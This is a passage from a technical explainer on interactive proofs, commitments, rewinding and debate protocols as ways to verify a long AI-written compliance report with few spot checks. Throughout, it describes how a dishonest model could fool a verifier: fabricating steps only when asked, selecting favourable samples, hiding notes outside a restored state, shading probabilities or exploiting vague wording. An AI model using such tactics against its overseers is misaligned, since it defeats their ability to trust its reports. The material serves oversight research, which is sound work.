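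3. They repeat this for y, and then for z. Each time, the verifier checks that the values at 0 and 1 add up to the number from the previous round.
4. At the end, every variable has a random value. The verifier calculates g at that one point and compares it with the last number.

The table follows the honest prover and one that claims a total of 13, with the same random choices.

| | Total claimed: 12 | Total claimed: 13 |
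|---|---|---|
| Message about x | 8x³ + 2x + 1 | 8x³ + 3x + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 11 = 12 | 1 + 12 = 13 |
| Value at x = 7 | 32 | 39 |
| Message about y | 66 + y | 66 + 8y |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 66 + 67 = 32 | 66 + 74 = 39 |
| Value at y = 50 | 15 | 62 |
| Message about z | 80 + 57z | 80 + 3z |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 80 + 36 = 15 | 80 + 83 = 62 |
| Value at z = 20 | 8 | 39 |
| Verifier's own value of g(7, 50, 20) | 8, so accept | 8, so reject |

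The dishonest prover passes every check but the last. To support a total of 13, it has to send a false polynomial in the first round, because the true one adds up to 12. Both polynomials have degree at most 3, so they agree at no more than three of the 101 possible values of x. If the verifier picks one of those values, the prover's next claim is true and it can be honest from then on. Otherwise, the prover has to defend another false claim.

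In g, the variables y and z appear only to the first power, so the prover has at most one lucky value in each of the last two rounds. Its chance of getting away with a false total is therefore at most

3/101 + 1/101 + 1/101 = 5/101,

or about 5%. The verifier has to reject any message of a higher degree than g allows, since the prover could otherwise choose a false polynomial that agrees with the true one at many more points. Using a larger prime reduces the error without adding rounds. With a prime near 2⁶¹, it would be about 2 × 10⁻¹⁸.

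The protocol is hardly worth using for eight terms, but with 30 variables there are over a billion terms and still only 30 messages. It reduces the whole sum to a single evaluation of g at a random point, according to a16z crypto's *The Sum-check Protocol*, part of the documentation for the Jolt proof system.

#### From sums to computations

Polynomials can represent logical statements too. If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, "A and B" becomes ab, "not A" becomes 1 − a, and "A or B" becomes 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). "For some x" and "for every x" combine the polynomial's values at x = 0 and x = 1. Each such combination can double the degree, so the full protocol includes extra rounds to reduce it.

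Adi Shamir used the sum-check technique of Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan to prove IP = PSPACE, which means that two classes of claims are the same. IP is the class of claims that a prover can establish to a verifier who runs in polynomial time. PSPACE is the class of claims that a computer can decide with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

The honest prover in that theorem may need exponential time, which is impractical. Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed a "doubly efficient" protocol, in which the prover's work is polynomial in the size of the original computation and the verifier's is much smaller. Their protocol treats the computation as a circuit, a network of simple operations arranged in layers. Starting at the output, a sum-check at each layer reduces a claim about that layer to a claim about the one below, until the remaining claim is about the input, which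 the verifier can read.

Chen and colleagues give the verifier's running time as roughly n + D, multiplied by powers of log S, where n is the length of the input, D is the number of layers in the circuit, and S is the number of operations. Reducing the soundness error to 2^(−σ) multiplies this time by σ. The circuit has to be regular enough for a small program to describe it.

The verifier saves a lot of work when many operations can run in parallel. Suppose a program compares every pair among 10,000 contracts and reports whether any two conflict. It makes nearly 50 million comparisons, but combining their results two at a time takes only 26 layers. The verifier's work depends mainly on the length of the contracts and the number of layers. If each operation needs the result of the one before, D is as large as S and the verifier saves no work.

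### Why prose gets no such guarantee

All these methods need a claim that is already written as equations or polynomials. Part of the compliance report could be written that way. If contract 17 allows 36 months and the law allows 24 without consent, a program can work out that the contract needs consent. But step 214, that customers agree to the 36 months when they sign up, doesn't follow from any equation.

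The method does not work with a lawyer as the oracle. Suppose x is 1 if the customer ticked a box, y is 1 if the form displayed the storage period, and J(x, y) is the lawyer's verdict on whether the customer agreed. The lawyer can answer for all four combinations of x and y. At the end of a sum-check, however, the verifier needs the value at a random point such as x = 7, y = 50. The lawyer can't give a verdict there because those values don't describe any possible customer or form.

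With only two facts to consider, there is a way around this. A simple polynomial matches the lawyer's four verdicts, and its value at that point, modulo 101, is

92·J(0,0) + 61·J(1,0) + 3·J(0,1) + 47·J(1,1).

The verifier could collect the four verdicts and do the calculation. But with 30 such facts, there are over a billion combinations, and the value at a typical random point depends on the verdicts for all of them. The prover could supply the value, but the verifier would have no quick way to check it.

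Encoding the verdicts doesn't help catch a false one either. If the prover predicts every verdict and encodes the list, a false prediction changes much of the encoded text, but the text is still a valid encoding because the format's rules don't depend on what the lawyer would answer. The prover can prove that the conclusion follows from the listed verdicts, so the lawyer doesn't have to check the steps that combine them. But the lawyer still has to sample the verdicts, and is no more likely than before to find a single false one.

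#### Theorems that fail when there is an oracle

Lance Fortnow and Michael Sipser constructed an oracle for which some claims that "there is no counterexample" have no interactive proof (recounted in Aaronson, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026, *A Relativizing MIP for BQP*). Their result shows that the difficulty is not limited to the sum-check method.

The idea is similar to the one behind the impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan. Suppose a prover claims that an oracle answers "no" to all 2¹⁰⁰ possible questions. A computer with little memory could check this by asking them one at a time, so the claim belongs to PSPACE when everyone can use the oracle. But if a single answer is "yes", a verifier with a million queries has only about a 10⁻²⁴ chance of finding it, and a cheating prover won't help.

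The PCP theorem also fails, as Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress. Consider the claim that the oracle answers "yes" to at least one question. An ordinary proof is a question that gets a "yes", which the verifier can read and put to the oracle. A PCP verifier reads only a few bits of the proof and tosses only a few coins, so it can ask only a limited set of questions across all possible runs. If only one question gets a "yes", it nearly always lies outside that set, and then the verifier can't distinguish this oracle from one that always answers "no".

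Some results about proofs still hold. Aaronson and colleagues prove that several provers who cannot communicate can convince a verifier of anything a quantum computer could efficiently decide, whatever ordinary oracle everyone can consult. According to Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, IP = PSPACE is true again if the parties can also query a low-degree polynomial that extends the oracle. For the lawyer, this condition would mean being able to give a verdict at x = 7, y = 50.

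#### A rule of thumb for AI safety

In 2025, Geoffrey Irving and Simon Marshall of the UK AI Security Institute proposed that a result about interactive proofs is relevant to AI safety only if it relativises. They reasoned that people can answer questions, but nobody can write a person down as a circuit or extend a person's answers to other number systems. One remedy is to add a second prover that argues against the first, because the theorem that such debates can decide every problem in PSPACE does relativise.

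Irving and Marshall present this rule as a heuristic, and they haven't defined precisely what makes a result non-relativising. Someone might find an application that breaks the rule, which the two would welcome because methods that don't relativise are often stronger. The rule concerns messy settings in which something like a human does the verifying, and other methods may work with a stronger verifier. Relativising is also not sufficient, because an oracle that both sides can consult represents the limits of human judgement but not the possible limits of the AI's own judgement.

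The rule is a good one for the lawyer, but it depends on treating the judge as a black box. If the company accepted the verdicts of a small AI model instead, each verdict would be the output of a known program. A prover could then give an encoded proof that the program approved all 10,000 steps, although the program could still be wrong about some of them.

### Where an encoded proof can help

Formal proofs are the clearest case for this kind of rewriting. A program can check a Lean proof by fixed rules, so a prover could encode the proof and a verifier could check it with few queries. Axiom's 43-million-line proof could in principle be checked this way, though readers can also run Lean.

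Programs that have already run are another case, and people use such proofs for them in practice. Guan and colleagues note that blockchains rely on short cryptographic proofs that a computation was done correctly. In their example for AI oversight, which is close to the compliance report, a model reads hundreds of pages of records and decides which laws a company has violated. The proof systems now in use can't handle that task without modification, because they have no way to deal with an oracle, even when the conclusion could still hold if some of the oracle's answers were wrong.

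#### Models that prove their answers

Amit, Goldwasser, Paradise and Rothblum propose training "self-proving" models, which give an answer and then use an interactive proof to convince a verifier that it is correct. For example, a model might output 21 as the largest number dividing both 63 and 84, along with the equation 84 − 63 = 21. The verifier can confirm that 21 divides both numbers. Any number that divides both must also divide their difference, 21, so no larger one exists.

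As Chen and colleagues describe this approach, soundness holds, as usual, for every question, but completeness holds only on average over a range of questions, so the model may sometimes fail to prove a correct answer. This is a sensible trade for an untrusted model because users can learn from a failed proof not to rely on that particular answer, while a benchmark score of 95% doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

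The approach works only for questions that already have an interactive proof, so it can be used to check the arithmetic in the compliance report but not whether a customer has consented.

#### Oracles with an algebraic structure

Chen and colleagues extend the method to oracles whose answers come from a low-degree polynomial. A database with a yes-or-no answer at each address can be put in this form. A standard construction produces a polynomial that gives the same answers at the real addresses and also has values everywhere else.

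1. The prover runs the computation and records its S queries to the oracle. It finds a polynomial G for which G(1) is the first query, G(2) the second, and so on.
2. It constructs a second polynomial, F, by putting G's values to the oracle, so that F(1) is the first answer, F(2) the second, and so on.
3. It fixes both polynomials with a cryptographic commitment, which prevents it from changing them later.
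4. It proves that the computation accepts when its queries and answers are those given by G and F. This involves no oracle, so an existing proof system can do it.
5. The verifier picks a random point u, asks for G(u) and F(u), and puts G(u) to the oracle. The answer should be F(u).

The last step needs one oracle query, no matter how many the computation made. If the prover has falsified even one answer, F is not the correct polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree at most S × d, where d is the degree of the oracle, agree at no more than S × d points. With 10,000 queries, an oracle of degree 100 and a number system of 2⁶⁴ elements, a false F would pass this check with probability at most about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. This protocol avoids the impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan by restricting the oracle instead of requiring the computation to be robust.

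Someone trustworthy has to answer the verifier's query at G(u), which is almost never a real address. For a company archive, a server could do this by reading the whole database and calculating the value. A single misquotation of contract 17 would then be as easy to catch as a thousand misquotations. The protocol also relies on a cryptographic assumption, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

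Chen and colleagues see the protocol as a first step towards oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn. Human judgement might have enough structure to be learned this way, but nobody has shown that it does. Their protocols also require the verifier to have a description of the computation it is checking, and they leave open how to handle tasks that people don't know how to perform. A company can describe a rule that compares storage periods with a limit, but it would find it much harder to write a program that does everything a good lawyer does when reviewing a contract.

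#### The statement still needs a reader

An encoded proof certifies a formal statement, but someone has to decide whether that statement answers the question. Suppose the company builds a table with one row per contract and columns for the storage period in months and for consent. The formal claim is that every row has a period of at most 24 months or a "yes" under consent. A prover can establish this with a negligible chance of error.

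If whoever filled in the table mistakenly wrote "yes" for contract 17, the claim about the table is still true and the proof is still valid. The wrong entry doesn't spread through the encoding, because the verifier compares the proof with the table, and the two agree. The rule may also be wrong, for example if the law treats backup copies differently and the table has no column for them.

The lawyer can read the rule and its definitions in full, since they may take up only a page. Checking the table against the contracts is harder, because the table may have thousands of rows and a single wrong "yes" makes the answer wrong.

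## Holding one AI to a single version of its argument

A spot check works only if the whole argument exists before anyone chooses which steps to read. Suppose the model gives the company only its "yes" and offers to show any of its 10,000 steps on request. When the lawyer asks for step 214, the model can write a true statement about some other contract and present it as step 214. It can do the same for every other step the lawyer requests, using its earlier answers to keep the new ones consistent. The lawyer then reads 300 steps that are all correct, although the model never wrote the other 9,700.

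A robust conclusion doesn't prevent this. Suppose the model reports that 600 of 1,000 complaints are justified, when only 400 are. When the lawyer asks to see its 512th judgement, the model can pick a justified complaint to show. If it does this often enough, about 60% of the complaints it shows will be justified, matching its claim, and its judgement of each one will be correct. Chen and colleagues point out that the verifier can easily check an answer by asking the oracle, but may not have the resources to check that the prover has shown the right question.

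If the complaints are numbered in the company's files, the lawyer can look up number 512. But in most legal analysis, each question depends on the answers to earlier ones, so the lawyer can't look up what the next question should have been.

### Committing to every answer in advance

A commitment fixes the prover's text before the verifier chooses what to read. The usual tool is a hash function, which turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint. If the model hands over the fingerprint of its report, it can't change the report later without detection.

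With a single fingerprint, however, the lawyer would need the whole report to check one step. A hash tree avoids this. For a report of eight steps, it works as follows.

1. The model computes a fingerprint of each step.
2. It joins the fingerprints in neighbouring pairs and computes a fingerprint of each pair. It repeats this until only one fingerprint, the root, is left.
3. It sends the root to the verifier.
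4. To open step 3, it sends the text of the step and three fingerprints: those of step 4, of the pair 1–2 and of the group 5–8. The verifier recomputes the root from these and compares it with the one it already has.

For 10,000 steps, each opening needs only 14 fingerprints. If the model could open a step with two different texts, two different inputs would have the same fingerprint somewhere on the path to the root. The verifier chooses a random key for the hash function at the start, so the model can't prepare such a pair in advance.

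Chen and colleagues use a hash tree to check robust computations, meaning those whose result stays the same even if a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. Their protocol has five steps.

1. The verifier sends the random keys.
2. The prover runs the whole computation, records every question and answer in a list, and sends the root of the list's hash tree.
3. The prover gives a short proof that it has a list which matches the root and leads the computation to accept. The proof also covers the questions, so each must be the one that the computation would ask after the earlier answers.
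4. The verifier picks 2/ε random places. The prover opens them, and the verifier puts those questions to the oracle.
5. The verifier accepts if every check succeeds.

The proof in step 3 has to show that the prover *has* a suitable list, not merely that one exists. There are far more possible lists than roots, so a list that fits the root and leads to a "yes" may well exist even if nobody could find it. Chen and colleagues get this stronger guarantee from a protocol that Joe Kilian published in 1992.

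With ε at 1%, the verifier opens 200 places. If the claim is false, more than 1% of the listed answers must be wrong, and 200 random checks miss all of them about 13% of the time. Chen and colleagues state a looser bound of 1/2, which also covers the tiny chance that the prover breaks the cryptography. Opening 300 places would reduce the 13% to 5%.

Each part of the protocol prevents a different way of cheating. The table assumes a list of 10,000 answers and 300 checks.

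| Missing part | How a dishonest model could get a false claim accepted | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment | Invent a true entry for each place the verifier opens | 0% |
| Proof that the list leads to the conclusion | Commit to 10,000 true answers that don't support the conclusion | 0% |
| Robustness | Falsify the one answer that decides the result | 3% |

#### Doing without cryptography

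A prover with unlimited computing power could find two texts with the same fingerprint, so the hash-tree protocol is sound only against provers with limited power. Chen and colleagues also give two protocols that are sound against any prover. The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors. D is the number of layers in the computation, and d is the number of levels of questions, where the questions at each level can depend on answers from earlier levels.

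| Protocol | Sound against | Oracle queries | Rounds of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| For questions that don't depend on earlier answers | any prover | 1/ε | D |
| For d levels of questions | any prover | d/ε | d × D |
| With a hash tree, for any questions | provers with limited computing power | 1/ε | a constant number |

If no question depends on an earlier answer, the input determines all the questions. The prover can then use an ordinary interactive proof to show that it has presented the right questions, and it doesn't need a commitment.

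With several levels, a few wrong answers early could lead to many different sets of later questions, and the prover could choose among them after hearing what the verifier asks to see. Chen and colleagues prevent this with a checksum for each level, which the prover sends at the start. Two different lists of answers that are both close to the correct one always have different checksums, so the prover can't switch between them. The checksum needs no cryptography, but its length grows with the number of wrong answers that can occur without changing the conclusion.

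The extra levels can add more work than they save. In a chain where every judgement depends on the one before, d is the number of judgements, so the verifier would need more oracle queries than repeating the whole computation would take. The hash tree avoids this problem. Chen and colleagues haven't tested any of their protocols in practice, and they leave open which real oversight tasks are robust enough.

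### Returning the model to a saved state

A company that runs the model on its own computers can also hold it to one version of its argument by saving the model's state, asking a question, and restoring the saved state before asking another. Guan and colleagues call this a rewindable interactive proof.

Suppose the model has finished its analysis but hasn't shown it to anyone. The lawyer saves the model's state, asks for step 214 and notes the answer, then restores the saved state and asks for step 6,020. The restored model has no record of the first question, so its answer about step 6,020 can't depend on that question.

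This works even if the model has never written the steps down. From the saved state, the model would give a particular answer to each possible question. Together, those answers form a complete text, and the lawyer reads parts of it by asking questions. The model can still lie, but its answer to one question can't depend on which others the lawyer asks. Guan and colleagues use this argument to prove that rewinding is as good as having the prover fix its text in advance.

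If the model chooses its words partly at random, the saved state has to include the source of that randomness. Otherwise the model could answer the same question differently each time the state is restored.

An older method is to question two provers that can't communicate. One answers all the questions, and the other answers one of them, picked at random, to check that their answers match. This exposes a prover that changes its answers only if the second prover is asked a question whose answer the first one changed. Under a general bound given by Guan and colleagues, a false claim could survive a run of this method almost 99% of the time, even if rewinding would almost always expose it with 80 questions.

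Their full protocol has the same aim as the hash-tree protocol. The prover encodes its judgements and the computation that uses them. The verifier reads a few places in the encoding to check that the computation leads to the claimed result, then recovers a random sample of the judgements and asks the oracle the same questions. The number of oracle queries is again proportional to 1/ε. The computation still has to be robust, but the protocol is sound even against a prover with unlimited computing power.

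Guan and colleagues give AI's growing scrutiny of cryptographic assumptions as a reason to avoid cryptography where possible. They cite two preprints from October 2026 that contain proposed AI-generated disproofs of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a standard assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve. A third preprint from that month shows that, if those disproofs hold, a faster algorithm exists for the elliptic-curve problem, on which many digital signatures depend. Hash trees don't rely on either assumption, but they rely on another that is unproven.

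#### A test on handwritten digits

Guan and colleagues tested their protocol on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The oracle was a small classifier that predicted the digit from only six non-blank pixels of an image, with 59.4% accuracy. The computation ran the classifier on many random sets of six pixels from one image and accepted a digit if the classifier predicted it for more than half of them.

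They aimed for a soundness error of 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion. The table gives medians over about 50 images.

| Sets of pixels | Verifier's oracle queries | Time to run the whole computation | Verifier's time, as a multiple of that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 76 | 0.06 microseconds | 6,976 |
| 65,536 | 76 | 15 microseconds | 46 |
| 4.2 million | 76 | 0.95 milliseconds | 1.17 |
| 67 million | 80 | 15.5 milliseconds | 0.12 |

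The number of queries hardly changed because robustness hardly changed. At every size, changing the result typically required altering about 31% of the guesses. If that many are wrong, the probability that 77 random checks find none of them is less than 2⁻⁴¹.

Checking became faster than running the whole computation at about seven million sets of pixels. The threshold is so high because the classifier's guesses had been computed in advance, which made each query almost instant. If a person had to answer each query, the verifier would save time at a few hundred judgements. At the larger sizes, the prover did about 60 times as much work as the computation itself required.

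The experiment used honest provers to measure the resources the protocol needs, so the soundness error was calculated mathematically, not tested against provers that tried to cheat. Guan and colleagues also chose images for which the computation was robust. And because the result was a simple majority, the verifier could have estimated it without a prover by sampling about 80 sets of pixels. The protocol becomes useful when a computation processes the answers further or uses them to choose later questions, but the experiment didn't test any such computation.

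In a second experiment, Guan and colleagues took Flock, an existing system for proving ordinary computations, and replaced its cryptographic commitments with rewinding. This made the prover 1.8 to 2.1 times faster. Part of the speedup came from a lower security requirement, because a rewound prover gets only one attempt, which the verifier sees. Flock's original prover derives the verifier's questions from its own commitment, so a cheating prover could privately try different versions of its argument until the questions were easy.

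#### Memory outside the saved state

Soundness fails if the model can store information somewhere the lawyer doesn't restore. For example, the model could write "asked about step 214" in a notes file, then read the note after the lawyer restores the model's state. An email account or another running copy of the model could serve the same purpose. The lawyer therefore has to cut off or restore everything the model can write to.

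Guan and colleagues also assume that saving and restoring the prover takes no work. Their protocol restores it before every query, and with a large model, each restoration means copying a lot of data.

### Hiding the sample or signing the sources

Some AI systems work on a task for months, as users send new documents and requests. For these systems, Goldwasser and Kalai use incrementally verifiable computation, in which the prover keeps a short proof of everything it has done so far. It updates the proof after each step without revisiting earlier steps, and a verifier can check the latest version at any time.

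Since the prover no longer waits for questions, the verifier starts by secretly choosing which places to check. It then publishes parameters that the prover needs to build the proof. The prover can't tell from these parameters which places were chosen. The verifier also keeps a private key, which it can use to extract the questions and answers at those places from the finished proof. It then checks them with the oracle.

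Nobody knows at the start how long the record will be. If the verifier picked 300 places out of a possible million and the model stopped after 1,000 questions, the sample would probably miss the record entirely. Goldwasser and Kalai therefore prepare a separate hidden sample for each range of lengths, with the maximum length doubling from one range to the next.

Their definition of soundness covers only provers that see the public parameters and nothing else. A prover that also learns which of its earlier proofs the verifier rejected might gradually work out which parts the verifier samples.

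#### Why a public rule for choosing the sample fails

A company might prefer a proof that any auditor can check without a private key. Goldwasser and Kalai's impossibility result for checkers that make no random choices applies to such proofs if the public parameters are much shorter than the input.

Goldwasser and Kalai's counterexample uses the claim that most of an oracle's answers are "yes". Suppose all 10,000 answers are "yes", and a fixed rule has the checker look up 300 of them. If the other 9,700 answers were "no", the checker would see the same proof and the same 300 answers, so it would still accept, even though the majority would now be "no". In the full proof, the oracle has to be fixed before anyone generates the parameters. Because the parameters are short, Goldwasser and Kalai can match each possible set of parameters with its own input and plan the deception for all of them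 in advance.

The result doesn't rule out public checking with fresh randomness. If the model publishes its whole report, ten auditors can each check their own random sample of it.

#### What a signature certifies

Signed answers let a verifier check even a fragile computation without querying the oracle, and they also make public checking possible. The oracle signs each question and its answer together, and anyone with the oracle's public key can confirm the signature. The prover gives a short proof that it holds a record in which every answer has a valid signature and the computation reaches the claimed result, so the verifier doesn't have to read the record.

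The check still works after the source goes offline. For a database that changes over time, Goldwasser and Kalai suggest including its version number in the question, so that the signature shows which version the answer came from.

A signed answer can still be wrong, for example if the company's archive holds an outdated sign-up form. Chiesa and colleagues note that the verifier also has to trust the signer to sign only genuine answers and keep the signing key private. And signatures don't show that the prover asked the right questions. If clause 9 overrides clause 4, the verifier can't learn this from a signed copy of clause 4 alone, so the computation also has to require the model to look up clause 9.

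### Arguments with confidential parts

A reader who samples a report sees the sampled steps, which may include medical records or trade secrets. Chiesa and colleagues ask whether a verifier could check such an argument in zero knowledge, that is, without learning anything except that the conclusion is correct. In one of their examples, an AI system uses an employee's medical records to decide whether the employee is fit to work at heights. The employer needs to know that the decision is sound but shouldn't see the records.

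They prove that no method works for every computation that consults an oracle, even if the verifier can do as much work as the computation itself. Their other example shows why. A developer claims to have a secret drug molecule that passes every laboratory test. A cheat could pick a molecule at random, pretend that it passed and otherwise behave exactly as an honest developer would. The verifier can catch the cheat only by testing that molecule, which requires knowing what it is. In a simplified mathematical version of this problem, any method that reliably rejects cheats therefore reveals the secret.

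Robustness lets the verifier ask fewer questions, but even one question can reveal the whole secret molecule. Adding a second AI to argue against the first doesn't help either. If both AIs know the molecule, the dishonest one can reveal it, and if only the first knows it, the same impossibility proof applies.

Signed answers solve the problem. The laboratory signs its results, and the developer proves in zero knowledge that it holds signed results showing that the molecule passed. The laboratory still learns the secret. Without signatures, a company with a confidential compliance report can give the sampled steps to a lawyer bound by confidentiality.

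### Applying this to a written report

A report of 10,000 steps is small enough for the lawyer to keep a complete copy, so much of the cryptography is unnecessary. A practical version of these protocols could work as follows.

1. **Freeze the report.** The model writes out every step and its citations, and the lawyer saves a copy that the model can't change. If someone may later dispute which version the lawyer checked, the lawyer can also send the report's fingerprint to a third party.
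2. **Draw the sample afterwards.** The lawyer uses random numbers that the model can neither predict nor influence. Deriving the sample from the report's own fingerprint would be a mistake. A report with 100 wrong steps passes 299 checks about 5% of the time, so a model that made trivial changes to the wording would need about 20 versions, on average, to find one that passes.
3. **Question fresh copies separately.** If a step is unclear, the lawyer gives a new copy of the model the frozen report and a single question. The copy must have no access to notes from other sessions. It may point to a passage in the report or a document, but any new fact it offers is an addition to the argument, and the lawyer shouldn't use it to excuse a faulty step.
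4. **Use each sample once.** If the model revises a rejected report, the lawyer draws a new sample and limits the number of attempts. A model that submits ten different reports, each with a 5% chance of passing, gets at least one accepted 40% of the time.

This procedure keeps some of the conditions that the theorems require and drops others.

| Condition in the theorems | In the practical version |
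|---|---|
| The text is fixed before the verifier picks places to read | Kept |
| The prover can't predict the sample | Kept, with fresh random numbers |
| Answers to separate questions can't depend on each other | Kept only if the copies share no memory |
| A proof shows that the judgements lead to the conclusion | Dropped, because no program can combine steps written in prose |
| The conclusion is robust | Dropped, unless the lawyer establishes it separately |
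| The oracle always gives the right answer | Dropped, because the lawyer makes mistakes |

For some tasks, the company can restore the proof and the robustness by changing what it asks the model to produce. Suppose it writes a program that takes the answers to the same ten questions about each of 1,000 contracts and uses them to determine whether that contract complies. The model supplies only the 10,000 answers. Once these are fixed, any computer can rerun the program almost instantly, so nobody needs a cryptographic proof that the answers lead to the result.

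If the program reports that 900 contracts comply, the company can make the more cautious claim that at least 800 do. That claim is false only if the model answered at least one question wrong on 101 or more contracts. More than 1% of the 10,000 answers would then be wrong, and a lawyer who checked 299 random answers without making a mistake would find a wrong one at least 95% of the time. Without the model's answers, the lawyer would have to review about 130 contracts, answering some 1,300 questions, to establish the same claim with a similar risk of error.

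## Using a second AI to point to the step worth reading

A random sample of 300 steps will probably not include step 214, where the consent is missing. A second AI that had read the whole report could name step 214, and the lawyer would only have to compare it with the sign-up form. This is the idea behind debate, in which an opponent argues against the prover and the verifier examines only the point they disagree on.

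In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a very short version:

1. The prover writes out every step of its argument.
2. The opponent names one step that it says is wrong.
3. The verifier checks whether that step follows from what it cites, and accepts the claim if it does.

The prover wins if every step is right, whichever step the opponent names. If the conclusion is false, at least one step must be wrong, and the opponent can win by naming it. The verdict is right as long as the verifier judges the named step correctly, however long the argument is.

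A fragile argument is as easy to check this way as a robust one, because the opponent has to find only one wrong step. The impossibility result of Barbara, Chiesa and Guan doesn't apply, since it concerns a verifier who faces an untrusted prover alone, and here the opponent reads what the verifier has no time to read. The method also still works when the computation being checked can query an oracle, so human judgement can serve as that oracle.

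### What the opponent has to be able to do

The guarantee holds only if one of the two AIs argues for the truth and finds the flaw when the claim is false. If the opponent misreads the law in the same way as the prover, it will name a correct step, and the lawyer will accept a false report. An opponent could also name a correct step deliberately so that the false report passes. The lawyer should therefore still check some steps at random, without telling either AI which ones.

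If the lawyer has time to read 300 steps, they can ask the opponent for the 300 most suspicious steps instead of one. The opponent then only has to narrow the error down to 3% of the report. Suppose its 300 steps include the error 80% of the time, and the lawyer independently recognises 90% of wrong steps. Together they catch a single error 72% of the time, compared with 2.7% if the lawyer reads 300 random steps.

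But a long list of objections also helps a dishonest opponent attack an honest report, because each extra objection gives the opponent another chance to get a true claim rejected. The opponent can pick the correct steps that look most like mistakes, so a lawyer who objects to 2% of correct steps on average may object to a much larger share of those.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues intend for people to judge disputed steps only during training. Once the models are deployed, the company accepts the prover's answer unless the opponent objects, so nobody else will catch a flaw that the opponent misses.

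### Twenty-three bits for a million operations

To count the bits a verifier has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues, in *Debate is efficient with your time*, treat the computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. The prover writes down the output of every gate, and the opponent names a gate whose output doesn't match its inputs. The verifier needs at most

log₂(size) + 3

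bits, where size is the number of gates. For a million gates, the verifier reads 20 bits to learn which gate the opponent named, one bit for the gate's claimed output and two for its inputs, or 23 in total. Doubling the size of the computation adds one bit.

No method can do much better. A verifier that reads k bits, choosing each one based on those it has already read, can look at fewer than 2ᵏ different places across all possible runs. If the result depends on all n bits of the input, those places must include every one of them, so k must be at least log₂ n. Letting the verifier use randomness saves at most three bits.

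The main theorem extends this from circuits to debates. It shows that a verifier that reads a number of bits proportional to log n can decide exactly the problems in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE plus a polynomially long hint that may depend on the input's length but not its content. The proof starts from an ordinary debate, in which the judge may need a long computation to decide who won. The prover then also writes out the judge's computation, and the opponent names a faulty gate in it.

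The paper's example of around 20 queries for a million-bit input, however hard the problem is, is too optimistic. If the judge's computation has n³ gates, the bound is 63 bits. That is still very little reading, but the theorem assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real models scale this way. Bits are also a poor measure of a lawyer's time, because naming one of 10,000 steps takes only 14 bits, but deciding whether customers agreed to something may take an hour.

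The count also has a use in pure mathematics, because a proof that some problem in NP needs log₂ n + 6 bits would also show that the problem needs circuits of at least 8n gates. The best such lower bound the paper cites is about 5n gates.

### Halving the argument

In another protocol from the doubly-efficient debate paper, the prover describes only the state of the computation at certain moments, instead of showing the verifier every step. The opponent uses these descriptions to narrow down where the error is.

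Suppose a program goes through 1,024 contracts and counts those that break the law. Only contract 17 does, so the true count is 1, but the prover claims it is 0.

1. The prover states what the count was halfway through, after 512 contracts. It says 0.
2. The opponent says which half contains the error. It picks contracts 1 to 512.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. The dispute narrows to contracts 1–256, 1–128, 1–64 and 1–32, then to 17–32, 17–24, 17–20 and 17–18.
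4. After ten rounds, only contract 17 is left. The prover says the count was 0 before it and 0 after it. The lawyer reads the contract and sees that the count should have risen to 1.

If the prover's claim about a stretch of the computation is false, then its claim about at least one half of that stretch is also false, whatever midpoint state it gives. An honest opponent can therefore always choose a half that contains an error. Narrowing 10,000 steps to one this way takes 14 rounds.

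The drawback is that the verifier has to read a full description of the state in every round. The state is a single number in the example, but in a legal analysis it includes every finding that a later step might use, so its description could be nearly as long as the report.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove a theorem about each protocol. T is the number of steps, S is the memory the computation uses, and l is the length of one question to the oracle. The table leaves out constants.

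| Protocol | Work for each honest AI | Work for the verifier | Questions to the oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halving | T log T | S log T | a constant number |
| Full text, one step named | T log T | l log T | a constant number |

The honest AI does only slightly more work than the task requires, and it wins even if its rival has unlimited computing power. The original 2018 debate proposal allowed the honest AI unlimited computing power too, which no real model has.

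According to *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), Canetti, Riva and Rothblum published a model similar to this kind of debate, with competing provers, in 2013. Their model, called refereed delegation of computation, lets someone hand a computation to servers they don't trust.

### When people disagree about a step

Both protocols assume that every question has one answer, which the verifier always gives. But people disagree on many questions. The doubly-efficient debate paper handles this by having the prover state what share of people would say "yes".

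In the paper's example, the prover reviews studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, and must leave out any with clear flaws. Suppose it claims that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in one study. If the opponent disputes this, people judge the study, and the prover wins if the share who find a flaw is close enough to three-quarters. If the opponent lets the claim stand, the two AIs generate a random number together and use it to pick "yes" with a three-quarters chance and "no" otherwise, so neither can control the answer.

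When judgements are uncertain, a prover could shade thousands of probabilities by amounts too small to dispute, and the shifts could add up to a different conclusion. The theorem therefore uses a number K to measure how sensitive the conclusion is to such shifts. If no judgement's probability changes by more than δ, the probability of the final answer changes by at most Kδ. The number of human judgements grows as K², so debate saves work only if K is well below the square root of the number of steps, which is 100 for a report of 10,000 steps.

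A conclusion that needs all 10,000 judgements to be "yes" can have a K of 10,000. Debate is therefore a practical way to check a fragile argument only when its individual steps are clear-cut. A "constant" number of judgements can also be large. Even for K = 1, the constants in the paper's proof call for about 20 million human judgements of the disputed step. The paper's Lean version of the proof has different constants, and nobody has tried to make them small.

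### Questioning a saved copy

A debater can also exploit vague wording. In step 214, customers "agree" to 36 months. If the opponent shows that the form has no box to tick, the prover can reply that customers agreed by not objecting. If the opponent then shows that the law doesn't count silence as consent, the prover can go back to treating "agree" as ticking a box.

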